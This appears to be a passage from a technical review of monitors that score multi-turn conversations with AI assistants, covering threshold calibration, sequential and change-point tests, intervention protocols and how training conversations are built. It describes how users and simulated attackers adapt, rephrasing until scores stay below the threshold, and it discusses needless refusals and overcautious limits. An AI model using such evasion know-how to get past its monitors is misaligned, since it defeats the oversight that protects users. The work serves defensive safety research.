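An early refusal may also achieve little if the user can continue the conversation. *Useless but Safe?* found that conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness whether the model refused outright at the first turn or partly complied. This evidence is mixed, because a statistical model in the same paper linked a safer first turn to a safer conversation. The users in the study were also benign. Acting a turn too soon is a less serious mistake when the monitor can take milder actions than blocking, as Guo and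 colleagues' monitor can.

### Why error rates per turn mislead

For a monitor that scores every turn, each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of 20 turns at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-turn conversation. To keep that chance at 5%, the monitor could flag only about 0.26% of harmless turns, or one in 390. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a chemistry teacher who sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. The false alarms therefore fall on fewer people, and the rate per conversation is lower than 18%, though usually still well above 1%.

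*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a high false-positive rate per turn. Its probe, which marks the turns that contribute to an unsafe outcome, wrongly marked 731 of 3,683 user turns (19.8%) in benign conversations. The test contained 587 conversations, with about six user turns each. If the errors had been independent, roughly three quarters of the conversations would have contained at least one error.

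### Setting the threshold

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a safety score sₜ, where a low value means danger, and raise an alarm at the first turn at which sₜ falls below a threshold λ. The false alarm risk is the probability that this happens at any turn of a safe conversation. To choose λ, the operator collects n conversations known to be safe and takes the highest threshold that satisfies

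n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here R(λ) is the share of the n conversations that the monitor would flag, and ε is the target. The added 1/(n + 1) counts the next conversation as flagged, which makes up for the limited sample size.

With 99 safe conversations and a target of 5%, the left side is 0.99 × k/99 + 0.01 = (k + 1)/100, where k is the number of these conversations that the monitor flags. This is at most 0.05 if k is at most 4. The operator therefore finds the lowest score in each conversation and sets λ to the fifth lowest of these 99 scores. If there are no ties, exactly four conversations fall below λ. The number of turns and the dependence between them don't matter, because each conversation contributes only its lowest score.

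This rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% on average over many calibration sets, but an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that limits this risk. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule based on the binomial distribution. If an operator wants to be 90% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, its rule allows only one of the 99 safe conversations to be flagged, instead of four. With fewer than 45 safe conversations, the rule sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

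Lower targets need more data. For a target of 0.1%, Schirmer and colleagues' rule requires at least 999 safe conversations and allows the monitor to flag none of them. The operator must also be sure they are safe. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the operator draws 999 at random without checking them, there is a 63% chance that at least one is harmful. The harmful conversation's low score would lower the threshold, and the monitor would miss similar conversations.

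An operator who cares more about misses can calibrate on harmful conversations instead and choose the threshold that flags the fewest conversations while keeping the miss rate below a target. A single threshold also determines the false alarm rate, so the operator can meet targets for both rates only if the score separates harmful from harmless conversations well enough.

### Tests that add up the evidence

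A single threshold reacts to the worst score and ignores the rest. A conversation with six moderately worrying turns may never cross it. Sequential tests combine all the scores so far and remain valid however often the monitor checks them. Sadhuka and colleagues designed theirs to detect agents that are heading for a wrong answer, but it works with any score. After each turn it computes

Mₜ = P(scores so far | unsafe) / P(scores so far | safe)

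Mₜ is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, computed from the monitor's scores instead of the user's messages. The test raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

Ville's inequality explains why this works. In a safe conversation, Mₜ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. The expected amount stays at 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. In an unsafe conversation, the logarithm of Mₜ grows on average at least as fast as that of any other statistic that behaves this way in safe conversations.

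The ratios of 5, 8 and 10 from the earlier example would set off the alarm at turn 2, when Mₜ reaches 40 but the probability of harm is only 3.8%. The test limits how many safe conversations the monitor flags, but most of its alarms can still be false.

The two probabilities in the ratio are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a small classifier for each turn on a few hundred labelled conversations. Because an estimated ratio can break the guarantee, they also offer a version that calibrates the threshold on the highest value of Mₜ in each safe conversation. A test by Schirmer and colleagues on mathematical reasoning supports this precaution, since the version with the fixed threshold exceeded its limit at targets of 5% and 10% for one of two models.

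Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with both sequential tests on conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful answers from an assistant. Llama Guard read each conversation up to the current turn, and every method used its probability that the text was safe as the score. All the methods kept false alarms within the limit. The sequential test with the calibrated threshold caught more harmful conversations than the other methods, but still fewer than 80% of them. The single threshold raised alarms earlier.

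The speed comparison is not quite fair, because each method's delay is averaged over only the harmful conversations it caught. A method that also catches difficult cases, where the evidence builds up slowly, will look slower even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. The score probably matters more than the choice of test. On a set of single exchanges, the catch rate came close to 100% using a classifier trained on the same data.

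Schirmer and colleagues write that sequential tests can control only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses makes it possible to control misses instead. The swapped test measures evidence that a conversation is safe, so an operator would use it to decide when to stop watching rather than when to step in.

### Detecting a change

A sequential test of this kind classifies the whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Change-point detection instead assumes that the scores may switch from one pattern to another at an unknown time. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that change-point detection is a natural way to monitor deployed language models.

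The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Yan and colleagues use in *SafeDream*:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − b)

Here Λₜ is the log-odds of the risk score at turn t, and b is the average log-odds in benign conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold. Because Gₜ can't fall below zero, a long innocent beginning can't offset risky turns that come later. The made-up example below uses a threshold of 4.

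| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λₜ − b | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary running total | −2 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 6, when the ordinary total has just returned to zero. This helps against users who change their minds or deliberately open with small talk. But a CUSUM left running on harmless scores will eventually cross any threshold by chance, so the operator has to calibrate it for conversations of realistic length. Mathematicians have proved that CUSUM detects a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but the classic proof assumes that scores are independent and have known distributions, and neither is true in a conversation.

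Yan and colleagues tested their system, which reads the assistant's internal activations and simulates how the conversation might continue, with and without CUSUM. Without CUSUM, the system caught more attacks (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and its average lead grew from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8% of benign conversations. CUSUM thus made the monitor slower and more cautious. Yan and colleagues did not compare the two versions at an equal false alarm rate, so we can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have done the same.

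### When users adapt

Calibration works only if the conversations used for it resemble those the monitor will check. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the calibration conversations and a new one are equally likely. Xie considers this assumption hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses, tools feed results back into the conversation, and developers update the models.

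The calibration rule treats each conversation as one unit, so adaptation within a conversation is not a problem in itself, but adaptation between conversations is. Someone who has seen which questions lead to a block can rephrase them in later conversations until the score stays on the safe side of the threshold. Harmful conversations then no longer resemble those in the calibration set, and a promised miss rate of 5% is no longer guaranteed. The limit on false alarms is more reliable because it depends only on how safe conversations score. But honest users can change those scores too, for example by adding long explanations after a needless refusal.

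Shen and colleagues let a simulated attacker learn from its failures against TurnGate. The attacker reached its goal in 26% of cases with one round of attempts and in just under 68% with five. Some of this increase comes from having more tries, and TurnGate does not use a calibrated threshold. Still, a catch rate measured on recorded conversations would have been little indication of the increase.

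Changing the dataset can degrade a monitor as much as an attacker can. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold for their weighted sum of risk scores on the CoSafe conversations, the monitor flagged all 120 ordinary chats between people and an assistant that they tested. With thresholds set on their synthetic conversations, the weighted sum flagged none of about 1,000 ordinary chats, while their trained network flagged 11.6% or 20.0%, depending on the version of the synthetic data. Pramod and colleagues found that even within one benchmark, choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points on average.

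Operators can recalibrate on recent traffic, and Xie suggests using change-point detection to decide when. The detector would track scores across conversations, and an alarm would mean the old threshold needs replacing. This should catch a new model version or a new group of customers, but probably not a few attackers who have learned to get the same scores as everyone else, because their conversations would hardly change the overall pattern of scores.

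## What the monitor does once it is suspicious

When a conversation crosses the monitor's threshold and raises an alarm, the operator might have the assistant answer more cautiously, end the conversation or ask an employee to read the transcript. A monitoring protocol specifies who acts, when they act and what follows each output of the monitor. Researchers in AI control use the same structure when the assistant itself is under suspicion.

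The choice of protocol matters most when the monitor is unsure. In the earlier example with three messages, the probability of malicious intent was 29%. If the monitor can only pass or block, the operator must either give full help to someone who may well be dangerous or block someone who is probably honest. A protocol with responses milder than blocking avoids some of these choices.

### Twelve possible responses

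TrajSafe, the monitor that Guo and colleagues trained, can take twelve actions, grouped into five families. The default action is to pass, and the other eleven are interventions. The made-up examples below show how the assistant might respond, under each family, to a user who asks how to get into an email account without the password.

| Family | Actions | Example of the assistant's response |
|---|---|---|
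| Engage | pass; answer normally but add a safety fact or caveat | explains the provider's recovery page and adds that it is for the account's owner |
| Probe | ask what the request means; ask about the user's role or permission; ask where the conversation is heading | asks whose account it is |
| Shape | generalise; leave out the risky part; reframe | explains how account theft works so that the user can guard against it |
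| Divert | suggest a safer goal; route to a specialist; refuse but offer related help | declines to open the account but offers to help write to the provider |
| Hard refuse | refuse with a brief explanation and no alternative | declines and briefly gives the reason |

These actions overlap. A generalised answer and a reframed one could be identical, and a refusal that offers related help is partly a diversion. The overlap matters little in practice, because the assistant receives an instruction in ordinary language rather than a label, and one instruction can combine several actions. Guo and colleagues use the labels to teach the monitor a range of responses and to analyse what it does.

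Routing to a specialist is the hardest action to carry out. Guo and colleagues define it as passing the request to an expert, a specialised tool or a stricter mode, but their monitor can only write to the assistant, which can do little more than recommend a specialist. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the monitor wrongly treated a medical exam question as a real consultation and advised the assistant to defer to a specialist instead of answering.

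### Advice that the assistant may ignore

When TrajSafe intervenes, it writes its reasoning, the feedback and an explanation. The program puts the feedback into the assistant's context as a system-side instruction, the kind an operator uses to tell an assistant how to behave. The assistant then writes its reply with both the user's message and the instruction in its context. Developers generally train assistants to prioritize such instructions over the user's wishes, but assistants don't always comply.

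Guo and colleagues don't describe any check on the assistant's reply before it reaches the user, so if the assistant ignores the monitor's instruction, the user still receives the reply. At the next turn, the monitor can read that reply alongside its own feedback and give a firmer instruction, but the user already has the information.

A monitor that gives frequent advice can still fail to prevent harm. Guo and colleagues built one such monitor by prompting alone. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, it intervened at 80% of the turns in malicious conversations, but the assistant still produced a harmful completion in 72 of the 132 conversations, compared with 114 without a monitor. The assistant's failure to follow advice probably explains only some of these cases. TrajSafe did much better with the same assistant while intervening less often, so some of the untrained monitor's advice must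 have been poor.

Advice can also last longer than intended. In Guo and colleagues' equations, the assistant's history includes all the monitor's earlier feedback, so the assistant still sees an instruction from turn 1 at turn 5. This is useful if a user returns to a harmful request. But if the first alarm was false, the assistant may stay cautious even after the monitor passes every later message.

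### The parent and the phone

Guo and colleagues' example of a parent and a sixteen-year-old son's phone runs for five turns:

| Turn | What the parent asks for | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to install a monitoring app and hide it from the son | tells the assistant to refuse and to suggest open alternatives |
| 2 | built-in or approved parental controls | passes |
| 3 | to intercept the son's text messages without his consent | tells the assistant to refuse, more firmly |
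| 4 | how to talk openly with the son about online safety | passes |
| 5 | monitoring apps that are transparent and based on consent | passes |

The assistant refuses at turns 1 and 3 and answers helpfully at the others. We can't tell from these decisions alone whether TrajSafe tracks intent or judges each message separately.

The monitor's written reasoning at turn 2 suggests that it judged the message in isolation. The reasoning describes the request as safe and legitimate and doesn't mention that the same parent had asked to hide an app one message earlier. A model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its decision, so this is only weak evidence that the monitor ignored turn 1.

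The turn 2 request is also less innocent than the summary in the table suggests. The parent still wants to monitor the son's messages, asks for a method that respects the platform's terms of service, and doesn't say whether the son will know. A monitor that took turn 1 into account could reasonably have let the assistant answer on the condition that it recommend only tools the son can see. TrajSafe came close. Its reasoning calls for guidance "with clear safety considerations and boundaries", but it left the feedback empty, so the assistant never received that advice. The assistant still had the instruction from turn 1 to suggest transparent options, which may have kept its answer safe whether or not the monitor took turn 1 into account.

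TrajSafe's training may also explain the pass. In a malicious conversation, the monitor receives full reward for one or two interventions and is penalized for any more. It intervened twice here, at the two most blatant requests. It may have learned to reserve its interventions for such requests, regardless of what it inferred about the parent.

The firmer refusal at turn 3 could reflect memory, since a second covert request after a refusal is more worrying than a first. But intercepting someone's messages without consent is alarming enough to explain a firm refusal by itself. A better test would give the monitor the turn 2 message many times, sometimes after a covert request and sometimes after a harmless one. If the monitor tracks intent, its response should depend on which request came first, at least in borderline cases.

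### A question as a source of evidence

At turn 2, TrajSafe could have instructed the assistant to ask whether the son would know about the monitoring. This would have been a probe of the second type, a question about the user's role or permission. Like the other interventions, a probe changes what the user receives, but it also gives the monitor new evidence, because honest and malicious users tend to answer differently.

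Suppose the probability of malicious intent is 29% and the assistant asks a user whether the phone's owner will know about the app. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Answer | Benign users who give it | Malicious users who give it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malicious intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmless | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Vague | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 39% |
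| The owner must not know | 5% | 40% | 8 | 76% |

The three final probabilities, weighted by how often each answer occurs, average 29%, the same as before the question. Asking therefore leaves the monitor's average suspicion unchanged, but it separates users who had looked alike.

The separation is useful only if it can change what the monitor does. With a blocking threshold of 50%, the monitor would block after the third answer and pass after the other two, so the question is worth asking. With a threshold of 2%, which suits a much more serious harm, even the best answer leaves the probability at 10%, so the monitor would block in every case and the question would only delay the decision.

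A practised liar expects the question and has a story ready. If 65% of malicious users gave the detailed, harmless answer, the answer's likelihood ratio would be 0.65/0.70, or 0.93, and the probability that the user is malicious would fall only from 29% to 27%. A monitor that still used a ratio of 0.29 would put the probability at 10%. Asking the question would make that monitor less accurate and give the liar an easy way to lower its estimate. A monitor trained against simulated users who lie badly could learn to make this mistake.

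Asking for more detail helps somewhat, because a false story has to stay consistent with the rest of the conversation. But the assistant usually can't check a claim about age, employment or permission. It can instead limit its help to what fits the situation the user describes, so that a lie does less damage. For example, if a user claims to be a parent setting up a child's first phone together with the child, the assistant can explain a set-up that the child will see. This gives an honest parent what they need but is of little use to someone who wants to spy.

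Some of the three types of probe provide better evidence than others. Asking what a request means mostly clears up honest confusion. Asking where the conversation is heading addresses the suspicion more directly, but it also shows a malicious user that the pattern has been noticed. Probes also burden honest users, who have to write another message and may have to disclose something private, such as why they are worried about a partner.

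TrajSafe's reward doesn't reflect these differences in how much each intervention burdens the user. In a benign conversation, it counts a clarifying question as an intervention, just like a hard refusal, and gives no direct credit for the information gained from the answer. This discourages clarifying questions to users who are probably honest more than the burden of answering them justifies.

### Blocking, partial answers and human review

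TurnGate can only deliver a finished reply or end the conversation, so it can't send the user a question. Blocking doesn't depend on the assistant following an instruction, because the program itself withholds the reply. But a mistaken block ends an honest user's conversation without giving them a chance to explain.

Shen and colleagues suggest two ways to continue after a block, either starting a new episode or deciding about each turn separately. The second would be closer to TrajSafe, but it would let a user rephrase the request until a version passes. Ending the conversation prevents this only if the user can't open a new one or the monitor remembers the old one.

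An operator could combine the two designs, with one monitor advising the assistant before it replies and another checking the finished reply. The second monitor would catch replies that didn't follow the advice. It would also need to block fewer replies, because the advice would already have prevented some dangerous ones. But both monitors would add delay, and if they misjudged conversations in the same way, the second would miss many of the same cases as the first.

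Limiting an answer to safe content requires the least certainty that the user is malicious, because an honest user still gets most of what they need. Yuan and colleagues train the assistant itself to do this, while TrajSafe uses shaping actions to request it for a particular reply. This approach works best when the danger lies in a detail that most honest users don't need, and badly when they do need it or when a user can combine several limited answers into something harmful.

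Human review is better suited to decisions about accounts than about single replies. A reviewer can read several conversations together and notice context that the monitor missed, but a user in a live chat won't wait for that, so the operator still needs an automatic response. Reviewers also have limited time. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor raised about 10,770 alarms. Reading those conversations at five minutes each would take almost 900 hours, with more than nine-tenths of that time spent on harmless ones. Reviewing only the highest scores or repeated alarms would reduce both the workload and the number of private conversations that employees read.

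### OpenAI's measures of October 2026

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do part of a monitor's work. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes training the assistant to distinguish news, fiction and expressions of fear from conversations that are moving towards threats. In another post, on sensitive conversations, OpenAI explains that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. ChatGPT should then refuse, calm the situation and guide the user towards support.

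On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced stronger measures in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), they include the following responses:

- If recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative about sharing information that someone could misuse.
- If a user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone, ChatGPT can close the conversation without human involvement.
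- If ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

OpenAI also bans accounts when it finds they have broken its rules on violence. It planned to start introducing the new safeguards within weeks of the announcement.

A user can get around an ended conversation by opening a new chat. The more cautious replies continue there, because they depend on recent chats as well as the current one. They also let OpenAI act on weak evidence without cutting anyone off.

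TurnGate blocks a reply that would complete what a user needs for a harmful goal, while ChatGPT may automatically end a chat because of a subject the user keeps returning to, even if it isn't about to give a dangerous answer. This could interrupt someone rehearsing an attack, but it could also cut off a frightened person or a novelist, depending on how OpenAI recognises fixation. OpenAI did not define the warning signs and acknowledged that it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

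Some of the new limits don't depend on intent. ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, though Constantin (2026) notes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that people can still ask how such attacks affected victims and communities. Lying about the reason for a request won't get someone more detail under this rule, but historians with honest reasons will get less detail too. OpenAI will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests violent intent.

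OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. This is the most serious response it described, because an apology can't undo a police visit to an innocent person. The number is hard to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny found no breakdown by outcome or place. OpenAI also did not disclose how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had paused or banned, so outsiders can't estimate how often these measures affect harmless users. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

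## How the training conversations are made

Monitors learn when to step in by training on labelled conversations. Operators have plenty of ordinary chats in their logs, but Mishra and colleagues point out that harmful ones are rare and often unlabelled. They used moderation labels to search 200,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT, for ones that escalated, and found 59. At that rate, collecting 8,000 harmful conversations would take about 27 million chats. Moderation labels are also likely to miss the conversations that matter most here, in which every message looks innocent.

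Even if researchers had enough real conversations, they couldn't label them with certainty, because the logs don't record the user's purpose. With a simulated user, they choose the goal before the conversation starts, so they know the label. Unlike an old transcript, a simulation can also continue after the monitor intervenes. But the monitor learns from what language models write when they play a user, and people may behave differently.

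### From a harmful request to a plan

Guo and colleagues train and test TrajSafe on HarmAmp, the benchmark they also used to compare harm in single messages and in longer conversations. Each scenario starts from a seed, which is a single request from an existing collection. The malicious seeds come from HarmBench and Hex-Phi, two collections of harmful requests. The benign seeds come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each malicious seed against three criteria:

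- the user needs real help from the assistant, beyond what a web search or a standard reference would provide;
- the result is a specific product, such as working code or a plan aimed at a particular target;
- the task falls naturally into at least three stages.

Benign seeds had to meet only the last two.

If a seed failed, Claude tried to rewrite it. For example, a request for a cruel reply to someone's post takes only one step, so the screening instructions suggest expanding it into a harassment campaign with several stages. This process removed 25% of the malicious seeds, and the researchers checked all the screening results. In the final benchmark, 242 of the 432 malicious scenarios (56%) are rewritten, compared with 47 of the 446 benign ones (11%). Claude was instructed to preserve the original harmful intent, but a harassment campaign is much worse than one cruel reply. HarmAmp therefore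 consists of cases in which a long conversation would be especially useful to a malicious user, and it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Claude then turned each scenario into a plan with about four steps. Each plan names the product the user wants and includes a persona (a short description of the user's skills, motives and gaps in knowledge). It also records how the assistant would add to the harm. In 63.7% of the plans, the assistant supplies expertise the user lacks. In 23.1%, it turns facts about a target into something the user can act on, and in 13.2%, it helps the user repeat or adapt an existing scheme on a larger scale.

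The guidelines require every step to contribute to the product and rule out steps that only set the scene or wear down the assistant's caution. Real users can open with small talk or ask unrelated questions to hide what they are doing, but these plans give a monitor few examples of this to learn from.

Guo and colleagues divided the scenarios into three sets that don't overlap:

| Use | Malicious | Benign |
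|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the monitor | 50 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 250 | 250 |
| Testing | 132 | 146 |

The benign training scenarios come from OR-Bench's general collection, while the benign test scenarios come from a subset that is especially hard to recognise as harmless. The test is therefore a stricter check for false alarms than the training was.

### Keeping the simulated user in role

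A model trained to refuse harmful requests is unreliable at playing a malicious user, because it may drop the role or refuse to pursue the goal. The conversation would still be labelled malicious even if the user had stopped asking for anything harmful, and the monitor would train on that mislabelled conversation. Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to play the user. They used 397 conversations from MTSA, an earlier project on multi-turn attacks, in which the user keeps pushing towards a malicious goal. They then kept the user model fixed while training the monitor.

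The same model also plays the benign users during reinforcement learning, although the fine-tuning taught it to pursue malicious goals. Its benign users may therefore be pushier than real ones. This could help, because the monitor can't use pushiness as a sign of malice if both kinds of user are pushy. But the benign conversations in training may then not look much like ordinary traffic.

For testing, Guo and colleagues used a different user model, Qwen3-14B, without this fine-tuning. This helps check that the monitor hasn't just learned patterns specific to one simulator. But Qwen3-14B may sometimes stop playing a malicious user, which is the problem the fine-tuning was meant to solve, and those conversations would probably end harmlessly with or without a monitor. That would lower every monitor's harm scores, so it would affect the absolute scores more than the ranking.

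As a precaution against misuse, the team will not release the fine-tuned user model. Other researchers therefore can't recreate the training conversations exactly.

### Twenty conversations for every goal

HarmAmp contains scenarios from which the models generate new conversations during training. Shen and colleagues instead use finished conversations. These are enough for TurnGate because a conversation runs exactly as recorded until the first block, and nothing after a block needs to be simulated.

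The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) starts from WildJailbreak, an existing collection in which harmful requests have benign counterparts that use similar vocabulary. GPT-5.2 sorted the requests by topic, and the team kept 200 harmful and 200 benign requests as seeds for each of two topics, chemistry and cybersecurity. They generated 20 conversations, or rollouts, from each seed, making 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations.

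A search program produced the harmful conversations. It tried several next questions and continued from the one that drew the most promising answer. If the assistant refused or gave a useless answer, the program returned to an earlier point and tried something else. It stopped when a judge model classified the information the user had received as enough to achieve the harmful goal, and the researchers saved the questions and answers that led to that point.

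MTID includes only successful routes, so it has no conversations in which a malicious user keeps asking and never succeeds. Such conversations would be common in deployment because assistants often refuse. The saved conversations also omit the failed attempts that a real user would have to go through before succeeding, even though a series of refused requests can be useful evidence of intent.

Conversations about the same goal tend to be similar. Shen and colleagues therefore assigned whole seeds to training, validation and testing, in a 70:15:15 split, so that no test goal appears in the training data. However, the 1,200 harmful test conversations come from only about 60 goals, so the results are less certain than they would be with 1,200 unrelated conversations.

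### How reliable the closure label is

The judge's decision to stop also determined the closure turn, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then rechecked. Shen and colleagues report no check by human experts and don't say how often the two models disagreed. They could have disagreed often, since the two models Pramod and colleagues used to mark the start of harm differed in about a third of the conversations.

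Closure depends on everything the user has learned so far, and it's also unclear whether the judge took all of that into account. The judge's published instructions contain a harmful goal and an assistant's response, and the judge decides whether that response achieves the goal. If the program inserted only the latest reply, the label would mark the first reply that is harmful by itself, and a conversation whose replies are harmful only in combination might never be labeled as closed. The program may instead have inserted an answer compiled from the whole conversation. According to Shen and colleagues, the recheck did consider the accumulated context, so it may have caught some of these errors.

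Labeling the harmful turn one turn too late trains the monitor to allow the reply that completes the harmful goal, while labeling it one turn too early trains the monitor to block a safe reply. Late labels are the more serious problem for dangerous subjects.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judges whether attacks succeed in the live tests of TurnGate. If Gemini consistently misses some type of harm, that harm could be missing from both the training labels and the test results.

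Benign conversations received even less checking, because their label comes directly from the seed. In one example, the user's stated purpose is to define the term "drug trafficking". The user asks which social conditions sustain the trade, then about family networks across borders, and finally about blind spots in border enforcement. TurnGate passes all three replies, while three other monitors each block one. Shen and colleagues count these blocks as errors, and a sociologist could well ask the same questions, but the last one goes far beyond defining a term. If many benign conversations drift this far from their seeds, some may contain replies that a careful reviewer would hold back, and the monitor learns to pass those replies too.

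### When length gives the answer away

A monitor can score well on a dataset by learning quirks of how researchers built it, without learning anything about harm. CoSafe is an extreme case, since its positive examples all have three user messages and its negative ones have one. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, counting messages gave a perfect AUC of 1.0, while GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations, reached only 0.659. Many of the negative examples are openly harmful requests, and a good detector of harm should give both kinds a high score, so the low AUC doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini read the conversations badly.

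Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum of risk scores had an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When they kept the positive examples but replaced the negative ones with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user messages, the AUC fell to 0.083, far worse than guessing. The ordinary chats changed topic more than the attacks did, and changes of topic raise the weighted sum.

Hiding the number of turns from a monitor may not stop it from relying on conversation length. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks with one automated method. They turned each message into an embedding and used the path from message to message to predict whether the attack would succeed. The AUC was 0.991, but every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Leaving out the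 turn count made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path.

Next, they kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was still 0.61 with only the first two turns, so a weak signal appears early. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect of length because it also changes the sample. About 70% of the original attacks succeeded, compared with 22% of the 2,926 that remained, so nearly nine in ten successful attacks dropped out. The successful attacks that remained had taken at least six turns and may be harder to tell apart from failures.

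Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing lengths, because the difference shows how much a method depends on length. All their conversations are attacks, so their results don't show how well the same features would separate malicious users from benign ones.

Conversation length may also be a real sign of harmful intent. When Mishra and colleagues compared the 59 escalating WildChat conversations with 59 benign ones, length alone distinguished them with an AUC of 0.68. The sample is tiny, but someone who pursues a harmful goal in steps may well need more turns than someone with a quick question. A monitor could use length as weak evidence if it were related to harm in the training data the same way as in real traffic.

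### Benign twins and hard negatives

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to test their running scores when conversation length can't help. The first version has 600 harmful conversations and 600 benign counterparts on matching topics. All have exactly eight user messages, so counting messages is no better than guessing, and the topic is only a weak clue to whether a conversation is harmful.

Other shortcuts remain. In the conversations that gather facts about a person, the benign twins discuss famous people while the harmful ones use invented names, so a monitor could separate them by the names alone. The wording is also repetitive because a program filled in a small set of templates. The 9,600 user messages include only 1,197 different ones, and the most common appears 200 times. Training and test conversations share these templates, so a monitor can do well on the test by memorising phrases.

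For the second version, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, which raised the number of different user messages to 3,359. The most common message appears 36 times. CRA-Net's AUC dropped on this version, which suggests that it had relied partly on familiar phrases, whereas a variant trained to ignore the type of attack had an AUC of 0.919 on both versions.

The benign conversations in MTID are hard negatives, meaning researchers built them to look like harmful ones. Both kinds use the same technical vocabulary and come from the same search program, so a monitor should not be able to tell them apart by vocabulary or style of questioning.

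HarmAmp also uses benign requests that sound risky, but its malicious and benign seeds come from different collections, and Claude rewrote more than half of the malicious scenarios but only about a tenth of the benign ones. A monitor might learn these differences in style, and testing on the held-out scenarios wouldn't reveal this because they come from the same collections. Guo and colleagues partly address this by testing on AgentHarm, for which a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the plans. But that test contains only malicious tasks, so it can't show whether the monitor wrongly flags benign conversations from an unfamiliar source.

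A simple way to look for shortcuts is to train a basic classifier on a feature that should reveal little about intent, such as reply length. If the classifier separates the two classes well, a high score on the same data is only weak evidence that the monitor detects harmful intent.

### Where a training example has to end

A finished transcript contains information that the monitor won't have when it must decide. A response-blind monitor, for example, has to act before the assistant replies. If its training transcripts include that reply, it could learn that a refusal usually follows a harmful request and rely mainly on the refusal, which won't be available in deployment.

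Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, avoid this problem when they train a component that steers tool-using agents away from harmful actions. Each safety example contains the conversation and tool results up to and including the user's final message, but nothing the agent does next. They also discard examples in which an earlier action has already caused the harm, because no later decision could prevent it.

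Dai and colleagues give the same agent the harmful task in one explicit request and keep a response that safely ends the task. They use that response as the correct answer for the original conversation, where the task is spread over several turns. The training input does not include the explicit request, so the component has to recognise the danger from the conversation itself.

TurnGate's examples end slightly later, with the candidate response, because TurnGate reads that response before deciding. Shen and colleagues also cut each conversation into one example per turn. If a harmful conversation closes at turn 4, the examples ending at turns 1, 2 and 3 are labelled "pass", and only the one ending at turn 4 is labelled "block". Labelling all four "block" would teach the monitor to block innocent openings that benign users also send.

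### Testing on human-written conversations

Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net only on CRA-Bench, then tested it on 972 conversations from elsewhere to find out whether training on synthetic conversations prepares a monitor for real people. The 750 harmful conversations are the positive examples from CoSafe, which the researchers describe as written by people or red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The other 222 are ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Each conversation has three user messages.

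| Monitor | AUC | False alarm rate when catching 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 | 100% |

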